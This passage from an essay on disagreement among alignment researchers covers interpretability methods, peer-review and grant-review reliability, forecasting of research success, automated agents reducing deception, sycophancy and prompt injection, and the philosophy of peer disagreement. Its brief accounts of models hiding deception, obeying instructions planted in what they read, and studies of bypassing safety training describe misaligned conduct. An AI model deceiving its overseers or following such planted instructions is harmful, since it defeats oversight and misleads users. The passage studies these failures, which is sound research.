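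In July, researchers at Anthropic published a more encouraging result using a different technique, the Jacobian lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For a given layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations would alter the final layer's activations, both at that point in the text and at later points. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix, *J*. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's usual last step, which converts activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words indicate what the activation tends to make the model say.

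These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model read fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", although the model did not necessarily mention any suspicion. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French and gave the franc as the old currency, but continued writing in Spanish. They concluded that the model uses a small set of representations for flexible reasoning and does most of its routine processing elsewhere.

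Anthropic invited outside experts, including Nanda, to comment. His response appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He called the original paper fantastic and was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, which he had already suspected. He was only somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice. He expected it to suggest explanations for strange behaviour but to miss a lot and raise many false alarms. He considered it, like SAEs, useful but limited and flawed.

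Nanda and two junior researchers also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. Tests involving several languages and spelling mistakes gave similar results, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because the researchers made errors or because the model was weaker. In a test of facts that take two steps to recall, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step before it, so the test was poor evidence that the model was reasoning through that step. Nanda still considered the core claims replicated. Anthropic chose the commentators, which makes a favourable response less surprising, but Nanda leads a team at a rival company and reported which of his own experiments failed.

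Most of the other responses were about consciousness. The neuroscientists and philosophers Anthropic invited considered whether the result suggests that the model is conscious. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* attacked the technique as an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. Someone could accept that criticism and still use the lens to look for hidden deception.

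The July paper did little to settle the dispute between the ambitious and pragmatic camps because each can cite it as support. A supporter of full understanding can say that researchers found an orderly structure inside a large commercial model, where sceptics expected a mess. A pragmatist can reply that the lens identifies only concepts that fit a single word or part of a word, and that the representations it picks out account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer. Gao's goal requires understanding both which quantities a model stores and how it computes them, but the lens, as Nanda noted, mainly reveals the stored quantities and little about the computation.

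### Which opinions moved

Opinions of SAEs now fall within a narrower range. The most optimistic view had been that their latents would be the model's true concepts. After 2025, Smith and colleagues thought SAEs in their current form were far from achieving this, and doubted whether such "true concepts" exist. Those who still liked SAEs mostly defended them as a way of generating ideas to check by other means. Opinion moved almost entirely from enthusiasm towards scepticism, as one would expect if the enthusiasts had lacked a relevant fact. But the sceptics of 2023 did not have better data. Nobody knew that fact before the experiments, and the earlier disagreement reflected this gap in the whole field's knowledge.

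Segerie deserves some credit for doubting enumerative safety before most of these tests. His wider claim has held up less well, because the Jacobian lens gives auditors at least a promising way to notice things that don't appear in a model's output.

Opinions about full understanding are much less settled. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. Ngo had made much the same argument against Segerie more than two years earlier, and no experiment in between had given either side a reason to change its position.

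The 2025 expert survey can't show how far the wider community moved after DeepMind's announcement, because it closed that same month. The respondents' split over features and circuits therefore mostly reflects earlier opinion. Surveying the same people again would be an easy way to measure any change.

### Facts, time and what counts as success

The remaining disagreement could come from different beliefs about whether full understanding is possible, whether it will arrive soon enough, or how much it would add to partial understanding. Changing any one of these beliefs can reverse a person's priorities. In the invented example below, an extra researcher adds 10 units of value in pragmatic work and 2 in ambitious work if it fails.

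| Researcher | Chance that full understanding is possible | Chance it comes in time, if possible | Value if it does | Expected value of ambitious work | Compared with pragmatic work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 50% | 100 | 26.5 | 2.7 times as valuable |
| Doubts that it is possible | 10% | 50% | 100 | 6.9 | 0.7 times |
| Expects AGI soon | 50% | 6% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 times |
| Thinks partial understanding is nearly as good | 50% | 50% | 20 | 6.5 | 0.65 times |

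The last three people all prefer pragmatic work, but different evidence would change their minds. Better circuits in large models should impress the first. The second would need evidence that AGI is further off, and the third would need an example of a danger that rough methods can't detect. None of the four thinks either kind of work is ten times as valuable as the other.

Nanda and Gao disagree about how far future methods will get, which is a factual question. Nanda sees no realistic path to the understanding that Gao is pursuing, though both can accept all the experiments published so far. Their dispute probably depends more on how soon research needs to be useful. Gao defends understanding against approaches with more immediate value, while Nanda chooses problems on the way to AGI and wants regular evidence that the work is producing useful results. If both were certain that AGI was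 fifty years away, Nanda would lose much of his case for present-day proxy tasks and might well support far more basic science.

They also use different standards of success, so new results may even widen the disagreement. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to judge research by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability. By that standard, a method that flags deception is a success even if nobody can explain why it works. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such targets crowd out understanding, because only research that scores well survives. Its example is a technique that translates activations into ordinary sentences. Users can't trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and the technique may invent the thoughts they are looking for. If the technique scored well on a practical test, Orgad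 and colleagues would count that as success, but this critic would not be persuaded.

Where researchers want the next person to work also depends on how many people already work on each programme. Suppose 150 people are pursuing full understanding, as Gao's programme does, and half of them switch to pragmatic projects. If each doubling of effort is worth the same, as in the earlier comparison with tiling agents, the next person to join Gao's programme becomes twice as valuable. A pragmatist could then start to want more people to join it without having changed their mind about whether it will succeed.

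## How well experts predict which research succeeds

Nobody can observe how much an alignment programme has lowered the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody has yet scored one against that final aim. Conferences and funding agencies can more easily check expert judgement. They can measure how far experts agree by asking separate groups to judge the same work, and how often experts are right by comparing those judgements with what the work later achieves.

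### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe a larger one from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Reviewers in the 2021 experiment did not know that a second committee had the same paper. Each paper normally had at least three reviewers per committee.

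| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same figure if committees had chosen at random | 75% | 77% |

The committees did better than chance both times, but a second run of the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 figure for split decisions slightly understates disagreement, because it counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as cases where the committees agreed. Without those papers, the committees split on 27%.

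The two committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variation in scores into quality, severity and individual opinion, much like the earlier model of alignment ratings. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. After removing severity, quality and individual opinion each accounted for about half the remaining variation, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

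If the three reviewers on each committee made independent errors, the two committees' average scores should correlate at about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Reviewers on the same committee probably shared some errors, perhaps because they discussed the papers, so part of the "quality" in the model may be one committee's shared opinion.

### Whether discussion or expertise brings reviewers together

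In 2021 authors replied to their reviews, and the reviewers then discussed each paper. Afterwards, the correlation between the two committees' average scores had risen only from 0.575 to 0.586. This suggests that the replies and discussions brought out few important facts, since such facts should have moved both committees towards the same score.

Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the people in charge of the split papers what the other committee had written. Respondents agreed that the other committee had been right in only 7% of responses, called the paper borderline in 48%, and stood by their own decision in 45%. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, so unequal information explains part of the disagreement. But responses covered only 99 of the 203 split papers, and people may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

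A survey of authors at the same conference gives stronger evidence that a lack of information only partly explains why people disagree about papers. Co-authors presumably know their own papers at least as well as any reviewer does, yet when they ranked papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

Reviewers of grant applications often agree even less. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 for average ratings in nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. Experience and expertise don't seem to improve agreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It tested many factors, including reviewers'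 experience and expertise, and found that most of the effects on agreement were small.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar result for biomedical applications. Pairs of reviewers with more expertise were no more likely than pairs with less to agree on whether an application deserved funding, and their scores were slightly further apart. Both groups agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. This difference is partly due to where the funding cut-off lies, since reviewers' scores differed more for the poorer applications.

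These results count against the idea that expertise lets reviewers see a shared truth that others miss, but they don't rule out that reviewers know different things. *Registered report protocol* points out that no reviewer can know a whole field, so funders may want reviewers with different knowledge, who may well disagree.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports a clear exception. It found very high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a European research scheme, even before they met to settle on a joint score. This may be partly because most of the proposals were good. If nearly every proposal scores highly, reviewers can give similar scores without agreeing on which one is best.

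### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both just counted each paper's references, so agreement does not show accuracy. To measure accuracy, they compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with the papers' citations seven years later, using a logarithmic scale so that a few very famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' predictions of whether a paper would have a major impact correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, mostly to other venues, and found a correlation of 0.22 between scores and citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

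Part of this contrast is a statistical effect of looking only at accepted papers. Suppose that scores and citations correlate at 0.3 across all submissions, that both follow bell curves, and that the conference accepts the top quarter by score. Scores then vary only about half as much among accepted papers as among all submissions. Score differences therefore explain less of the variation in citations relative to other factors, and the correlation among accepted papers falls to 0.15. The rejected papers cover a wider range of scores, so their correlation falls only to 0.22.

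This matches the figure for rejected papers, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for all submissions. Someone who saw only the accepted papers would greatly underestimate how informative the scores are. The 0.05 that Cortes and Lawrence found is still about two standard errors below 0.15, so reviewers may really be worse at ranking good papers, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

Combining accepted and rejected papers would restore the full range, but accepted papers appear sooner and get more attention, which probably brings them extra citations. This is part of the reason the combined correlation looks strong.

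Even a correlation of 0.3 is modest. Under the same assumptions, a guess that the higher-scored of two random submissions will get more citations would be right about 60% of the time.

Studies of grants have the same difficulty, because funders can see results only from projects that went ahead. Li and Agha (2015) found that US National Institutes of Health grants with better review scores produced more heavily cited work. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data for the 102,740 funded grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. They concluded that within this group the scores were a poor guide to which grants would be most productive.

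The two findings are compatible. With so many grants, even a weak relation between reviewers' scores and results is easy to detect, and leaving out the lower scores makes that relation weaker. A funder who wants to discard hopeless applications can therefore rely on reviewers more than the second finding suggests. The second finding is more relevant to a funder who has already discarded those applications and must choose among the best.

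### Choosing between two research ideas

Citations take years to accumulate and depend on much besides quality. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a quicker measure of success in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of methods from published AI papers, such as two ways of bypassing a model's safety training, and asked which method in each pair had done better on most of several benchmarks, or standard tests.

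Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics including alignment, judged 45 pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on each. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance.

Individuals agreed with the majority vote 75% of the time, which is not much higher than chance. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate researcher in each topic after seeing the answers, and these five researchers together scored 60%. Luck alone could easily produce this score, since the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would get 69% right on average.

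The experts may still have had some skill. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, and a group whose true accuracy was 60% would get 22 or fewer right about one time in twelve. But the experts also seem to have shared at least one mistake, which was that they often picked the more mathematically complex method when it was the one that didn't work.

Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of their full set of 1,585. Its lead over the experts is not conclusive because 45 pairs is a small sample. But the result on the full set shows that published research contains clues about which methods will work, so the experts' failure does not mean that the outcomes were unpredictable.

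Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) followed this up in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, but did not compare their model with humans. They trained a much smaller model on about 10,600 pairs from public rankings of language-processing methods. It got 77.1% of new pairs from those rankings right, against 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right method in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

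When Mule and colleagues tested the same model on recent methods from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored only 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Its advantage therefore depended largely on having seen many past results from the field it was tested on. Alignment researchers could collect past results for narrow technical tasks, but there are none for preventing an AI catastrophe.

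### Methods for fixing known alignment failures

Some alignment work is narrow enough to score. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) asked 28 researchers for training methods that would reduce failures such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. They chose the failures they were most confident of fixing and had up to eight hours for each idea. A second expert reviewed every proposal before Chen and colleagues accepted it.

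Chen and colleagues then used the 30 proposals to train small language models. A method's score was roughly how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed, averaged over several benchmarks. A method scored zero if the model failed to improve on even one benchmark or became significantly worse at general tasks. The proposals covered seven failures, and for three of them no human idea scored above zero. This is a poor record for methods that two experts had thought worth trying, although the researchers who proposed them had no chance to test and revise them.

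The automated researchers, teams of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, could do both. Their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The agents could learn from each attempt, and their result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which overstates its quality. The 28 participants also may not represent the strongest alignment researchers. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic.

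Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no noticeable difference. On these tasks, being able to try many methods and measure the results seems to have mattered more than an experienced person's view of where to start.

The scores were an imperfect guide to what people care about. When agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on one similar benchmark and widened it by 12% on another. Using several benchmarks at once worked much better, and the resulting methods also improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen.

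Even then, the ranking was least informative near the top. Chen and colleagues separately audited four methods for reducing deception by having another model try to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The bottom-ranked method scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, where lower scores are safer. They tested only four methods for each of two failures and warn that this is too few to establish a pattern, but the result resembles the one for accepted NeurIPS papers.

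The experiment also provides little evidence on the programmes that alignment researchers argue about most. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks and contrasted them with harder problems such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers can't repeatedly test and improve a method if they can't tell whether it worked, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are hard to check, so research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

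### Whether disagreement is a sign of large upside

Strong disagreement about a project can mean that it has a chance of doing unusually well. Suppose two programmes have the same median rating, but the standard deviation of the ratings on a base-10 logarithmic scale is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. If the ratings accurately reflect the range of possible outcomes and are normally distributed on that scale, the first programme's expected value is about 1.9 times its median and the second's is about 14 times. The more disputed programme is then about seven times as valuable in expectation, because of the small chance that it is extremely good.

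This calculation works only if the disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the programme. If people disagree because they rated carelessly or used the scale differently, a wider spread of ratings doesn't make the programme more valuable.

Funders usually average reviewers' scores and ignore how much they vary. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examines 227 successful applications from 1999 to 2006 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed, measuring disagreement by the standard deviation and range of reviewers' scores. But a sample of successful applications leaves out most of the projects that would test whether disagreement predicts citations. Scores ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and only 11% of applications succeeded. A project scored 1 by half the panel and 4 by the other half would probably have been rejected because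 its average was 2.5.

A better test could use papers from NeurIPS 2021, where two committees reviewed some of the submissions. NeurIPS accepted these papers if either committee recommended them and nobody found a fatal flaw, which let in 92 papers that it would otherwise have rejected. Someone could compare their later influence with that of papers both committees liked. Many of the 92 were borderline, however, and results for papers that everyone finds adequate may not apply to papers that half the reviewers think brilliant.

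Reviewers do turn down influential work. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of those it accepted, but that doesn't show that its reviewers disagreed about it. Cortes and Lawrence make a more cautious case for tolerating disagreement. They argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it is better that they make different ones, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time. This is a good reason to have several independent funders, but neither this argument nor any of these outcomes gives a funder reason to prefer a project just because people disagree about it. The funder would do better to ask the project's supporters what they expect to happen and why.

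### What carries over to alignment programmes

These studies compare papers, grants or methods within a field, mostly by citations or benchmark scores. Alignment rankings compare whole programmes by their effect on a distant outcome, so the studies' exact figures don't apply to them. Citations are a particularly weak substitute for that outcome, since a fashionable topic can attract many citations without making AI safer.

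Whole programmes may be easier to rank than papers if they differ more in value. If the true differences between programmes were twice as large as those between NeurIPS papers, and reviewers made errors of the same size, the intraclass correlation would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. But the errors could easily be larger too, because a reviewer can check a paper's proof or experiment, whereas someone rating an alignment programme has to judge whether unfinished work will matter in a situation nobody has seen.

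Disagreement among alignment researchers is more likely to resemble disagreement among reviewers in its causes than in its size. Reviewers who read the same paper often reach different conclusions, and discussion or greater expertise seems to bring them only slightly closer. An alignment survey would therefore probably show a wide spread of ratings even if no group of respondents had special knowledge. A researcher who claims such knowledge needs better evidence than seniority, such as a record of correct predictions about experiments.

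There is also some reason to trust experts more when they dismiss a programme than when they choose between two they consider good. Reviewers are slightly better at identifying weak papers than at ranking good ones, and claims that one programme is vastly better than another often depend on the second being nearly worthless. But the difference is only slight, and it comes from papers that reviewers could read in full. It offers less support for dismissing a programme such as agent foundations, whose critics and supporters disagree about what problem it needs to solve.

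## Whether a researcher should keep a confident view that peers reject

Suppose Ruth, an alignment researcher, thinks that one more person in programme A is worth a hundred more in programme B. Her colleague Owen is just as able and has read the same papers, but he thinks the reverse. They have talked it over at length, and neither has found a fact that the other lacked. Some philosophers, called conciliationists, think Ruth should move a good way towards Owen's opinion. Others defend the steadfast view, on which she may keep her own if the evidence supports it.

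### The case for moving

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal weight view, a strong form of conciliationism. In Elga's sense, Ruth counts Owen as a peer if she thinks that, if they disagree about a programme, they are equally likely to be mistaken. When they do disagree, she should be only 50% confident that she is the one who is right. In judging this, she must set aside her own reasoning about A and B, but she may consider the circumstances, such as whether Owen was too tired to think clearly.

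Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident in her own judgement whenever they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she could conclude, without checking a single race, that she had been right in about seventy and was clearly the better judge. Elga considers this absurd. His argument applies well to alignment, because researchers seldom find out who was right. By the same reasoning, a researcher could spend a whole career treating each disagreement with a peer as further evidence of the peer's poor judgement.

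The philosopher David Christensen uses a simpler case in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one works out that they owe $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should explain the disagreement without relying on the disputed calculation. If their own mistake is as good an explanation as their friend's, they should move towards the friend's answer. So Ruth can't argue that Owen must have made a mistake because A is better. She needs an independent reason to doubt him, such as a financial interest in B.

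Christensen allows an exception when a friend's answer is absurd, such as a share of $450 that exceeds the whole bill. Checking the share against the total is more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't done it. Ruth might think Owen's answer equally absurd, since their ratios differ by a factor of 10,000, but Owen thinks the same of hers. Elga argues that if each finds the other's answer insane, and neither has been right more often in such cases, they are again equally likely to be right. Ruth and Owen also have no comparable quick check on the value of a research programme.

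If Ruth gives Owen's opinion as much weight as her own, A and B have the same expected value, as long as the better programme would be worth the same whichever one it is. She then has to give up her specific claim about which programme is better, but she can keep the general claim that one is vastly better, because Owen agrees.

### The case for standing firm

In 2005 the philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that who should change their mind in a disagreement depends on who has judged the evidence correctly. If the evidence favours A and Ruth sees this, she may keep her opinion and Owen should change his. As Christensen recounts, Kelly compared two imaginary worlds that contain the same arguments about a puzzle in decision theory. In one world opinion is evenly divided, while in the other everyone happens to agree. Kelly thought a student should be equally confident of the answer in both worlds.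 By the same reasoning, the arguments for B would be no weaker if Owen had happened to become a doctor instead.

Christensen replies that Ruth always knew she might be wrong, but Owen's actual disagreement makes it more likely that she is. Imagining opponents is no substitute, because someone who has misjudged the evidence will probably also misjudge how a reasonable opponent would assess it.

Kelly later accepted part of this. His *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) describes a mathematician who finds a sound proof and shows it to her colleagues separately, and each tells her it contains a mistake. They are wrong, but she should still become less confident, because she can make mistakes and their verdicts are evidence that she has made one.

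He still rejects the equal weight view because it gives the original evidence no weight once people have formed opinions about it. Suppose the evidence justifies only 30% confidence in a claim, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they average their opinions, they reach 80%. Under the equal weight view, this is reasonable, although neither has given the other a good reason for it. Two enthusiasts for the same research programme could therefore count as reasonable in their optimism just by averaging their opinions.

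On Kelly's "total evidence view", Ruth should consider both the original evidence and other people's reactions to it. Owen's opinion gives her a reason to move towards neutrality, but the original evidence still counts. As with pooled ratings, opinions count for less when people did not form them independently. In Kelly's example of a philosophical dispute, people trained at Oxford mostly took one side and people trained at Harvard mostly took the other. Ruth may therefore discount critics who all learned from the same mentors, but she has to discount her own allies for the same reason.

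The difficulty with Kelly's view is that Ruth may be unable to tell whether she or Owen has judged the evidence correctly. Kelly admits that good and bad reasoning can feel exactly the same, but argues that someone who correctly recognises what the evidence supports is still better justified than someone who only seems to. Even if he is right, this doesn't help a funder who hears Ruth and Owen both claim to have recognised it.

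Kelly also thinks that other people's opinions matter most when the original evidence is limited. Ruth may have good evidence about how well a method works on current models, but she has very little about how much programme A will reduce the chance of a catastrophe. So on Kelly's view, too, she should probably become much less confident. He and Elga would disagree more about the mathematician's case than about Ruth's.

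Ruth might reply that she and Owen are both reasonable, because the same evidence can support more than one opinion. Kelly is inclined to think this possible. Christensen objects with a case in which two doctors must choose a treatment for a dangerously ill patient. The first is 65% confident in one diagnosis and the second is 65% confident in another, because the first cares more about simplicity and the second about fit with the data. If the first doctor's treatment is excruciating, it seems wrong for her to insist on it while admitting that her colleague's opinion is just as well supported. Ruth would be in a similar position if she urged a funder to close programme B.

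Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many able philosophers reject the equal weight view, a form of conciliationism, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident that it is true. This is a reason not to treat the view as a settled rule, but it gives Ruth no evidence for programme A.

### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that under certain conditions two people cannot knowingly disagree. The two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they receive any evidence, and each updates correctly on some private information. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

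The proof uses *M*, the narrowest fact that is common knowledge between Ruth and Owen. Ruth might have received any of several pieces of private information compatible with *M*. Because her probability for the event is common knowledge, each of them must lead her to the same probability, *q*, so the prior probability of the event given *M* is also *q*. By the same reasoning, if Owen's probability is *r*, the prior probability given *M* is *r*. They share a prior, so *q* = *r*. The argument also works for expected values, so it covers estimates of how much a programme is worth.

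Ruth and Owen do not meet these conditions:

- They probably don't share a prior. One may have expected from the start that alignment would be hard, and the other that it would be easy. As Kelly notes, most Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities, deny that there is only one rational prior.
- Their opinions are only roughly known. A remark that B is "promising", or a 4 out of 5 in a survey, does not reveal an expected value. Even when someone publishes a number, readers may doubt that it is what the person really thinks.
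- They don't update perfectly. When Sempere asked people to compare pieces of research, some contradicted themselves by a factor of ten or more.

If Ruth and Owen still disagree after a long discussion, at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed, but they can't tell from the theorem which one, or who reasoned badly, if anyone did. The theorem also doesn't imply that they should adopt a view halfway between theirs, since pooling what they know could make both of them more confident in A.

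### Disagreement on many linked questions

Elga argues that the equal weight view, despite appearances, does not require people to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question, because people often do not count their opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible, and also about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these other questions, so even before considering abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too.

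One might object that Ann should treat all these questions as one large dispute and give Beth's views on it equal weight. Elga replies that if Ann sets aside her opinions on all of them, she has too little left to judge how reliable Beth is about ethics, so the equal weight view gives no definite answer.

Alignment has similar clusters of questions, as in the agent foundations dispute. If Ruth thinks Owen is wrong about how suddenly AI systems will gain new abilities and how much current models can teach us about later ones, she will also expect him to misjudge research programmes.

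Elga's argument shows at most that Ruth doesn't have to give Owen equal weight. It gives her no reason to think she is right, and Owen can use it to dismiss her in the same way. If they used it this way, each would be trusting a colleague less for disagreeing, without checking any answers, which is close to what Elga objected to in the horse-race example.

Kelly also objects that whether Ruth can keep her opinion would depend on the order in which she learns the same facts about Owen. If she first hears about all the questions on which they disagree, she decides that he is not a peer and keeps her opinion. When she later discovers that they agree on many other things, she thinks he was right by luck. If she had heard about the agreements first, she would have accepted him as a peer. Under Elga's argument, she could not then have demoted him because of the disagreements, so she could not have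 kept her opinion.

Dismissing peers also has a practical drawback. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*, which uses two disagreeing palaeontologists as its example, warns that people who can easily dismiss a peer lose a reason to re-examine their own position or look for better evidence.

Most alignment researchers have more common ground than Ann and Beth. They generally agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, they read the same experiments, and their opinion on one question doesn't always determine their opinions on the others. Elga says that when two people share much of their outlook and differ on only a few linked questions, they may well have to treat each other as peers and give each other's views significant weight. Researchers can also check the answers to some of the linked questions in alignment, such as whether a method will work on a larger model. Ruth and Owen could use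 these to assess each other without first settling the whole dispute.

### The debate about modesty

Effective altruists had the same argument in 2017, as did the rationalist community, a group interested in improving human reasoning that overlaps heavily with alignment research. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis argued that people should usually follow an idealised consensus of experts and give little weight to which view they personally find most persuasive. He distinguished the confidence someone has "by their own lights" from their confidence all things considered, which takes account of what other people think.

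This distinction would help anyone who collects opinions about research programmes. If Ruth has already moved halfway towards her colleagues' views, an average of everyone's answers will count their views twice. A survey should therefore ask for her own impression, before any adjustment for what her colleagues think. A funder who consults only Ruth should ask for her overall opinion, with that adjustment included.

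Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, attacked modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published later that year. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan. He had thought its monetary policy was much too tight and was costing the country a great deal, and he took Japan's stronger growth after the bank changed course as confirmation. He was siding with economists who had already made the case, not claiming to be cleverer than central bankers, and he thought the bank's officials had little to gain personally from getting the policy right. By contrast, he thought an amateur should not expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spotted a mispriced share could already have made money by trading it.

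By Yudkowsky's standard, alignment researchers are quite possibly wrong as a group about which programmes are best, since nobody profits from correcting them. But people in every camp can explain why their opponents would keep making mistakes. A supporter of agent foundations can say that interpretability attracts people because it produces publishable results, and an interpretability researcher can reply that agent foundations attracts people because experiments rarely prove them wrong. These explanations show only that an error could last, so Ruth still needs evidence that Owen is the one making it.

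Lewis's advice is also hard to apply because there is no consensus for Ruth to follow. The result depends on whether she counts everyone in machine learning, everyone in alignment or only the specialists in A and B. If those specialists are evenly divided, modesty gives the same result as the equal weight view.

### What would justify a claim to know more

Some people say they know something that they cannot explain. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, disagreed about politics with people who were at least as good at weighing the same evidence. He was inclined to think he had some "incommunicable insight" that they lacked. Christensen objects that the disagreement itself is van Inwagen's only sign of this insight, and his opponents could cite it just as well.

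A feeling of being better informed is weak evidence because people on both sides usually have it. Suppose that 95% of people who are better informed than their opponent feel better informed, and so do 85% of those who aren't. If Ruth starts out 50% confident that she is better informed, the feeling should raise her confidence to only about 53%.

A track record is much stronger evidence. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that she and Owen are equally good judges and a 50% chance that she is right in three-quarters of their disagreements. If they then make opposite predictions about twenty experiments and she is right about fifteen, she should be about 93% confident that she is the better judge.

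Even this would not justify her claim about A and B. If she is 75% likely to be right about which programme is worth 100 units and which is worth 1, A is only about three times as valuable as B in expectation. For A to be ten times as valuable, she would need to be about 92% confident, as in the earlier example of hard and easy alignment. Here, that means being right in roughly eleven of every twelve disagreements with Owen. Also, someone who has predicted experiments well may not be good at predicting how a whole programme will affect the risk from AI.

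Ruth can also justify more confidence if she has unpublished results that Owen hasn't seen. But he may have some too, so she should ask before assuming she has the advantage. If she shows him hers and he doesn't change his mind, either they were less decisive than she thought or he has misread them, and they have an ordinary disagreement over shared evidence. If her employer keeps the results secret, she could let an independent reviewer examine them. A funder who can't check them at all has little reason to accept a hundredfold claim.

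Lastly, Ruth may have an argument that Owen cannot answer. Kelly is right that Owen's remaining unpersuaded doesn't show the argument is bad, since reasonable people sometimes fail to recognise good evidence. But Ruth has a better claim to keep her confident view if Owen accepts her premises, agrees that they count against B, and has no reply. Nate Soares's argument about the sharp left turn did not meet this standard, because Rohin Shah could reply that such a turn was unlikely.

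Ruth may find it easier to meet these standards when she disagrees with people outside her field. Christensen accepts that people often have impartial reasons to trust their own judgement over someone else's, for example because they have thought about a question for longer. An interpretability researcher with ten years' experience can reasonably discount a newcomer's opinion of a particular technique, but her experience gives her no reason to discount the opinion of an equally experienced colleague.

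### Choosing what to work on

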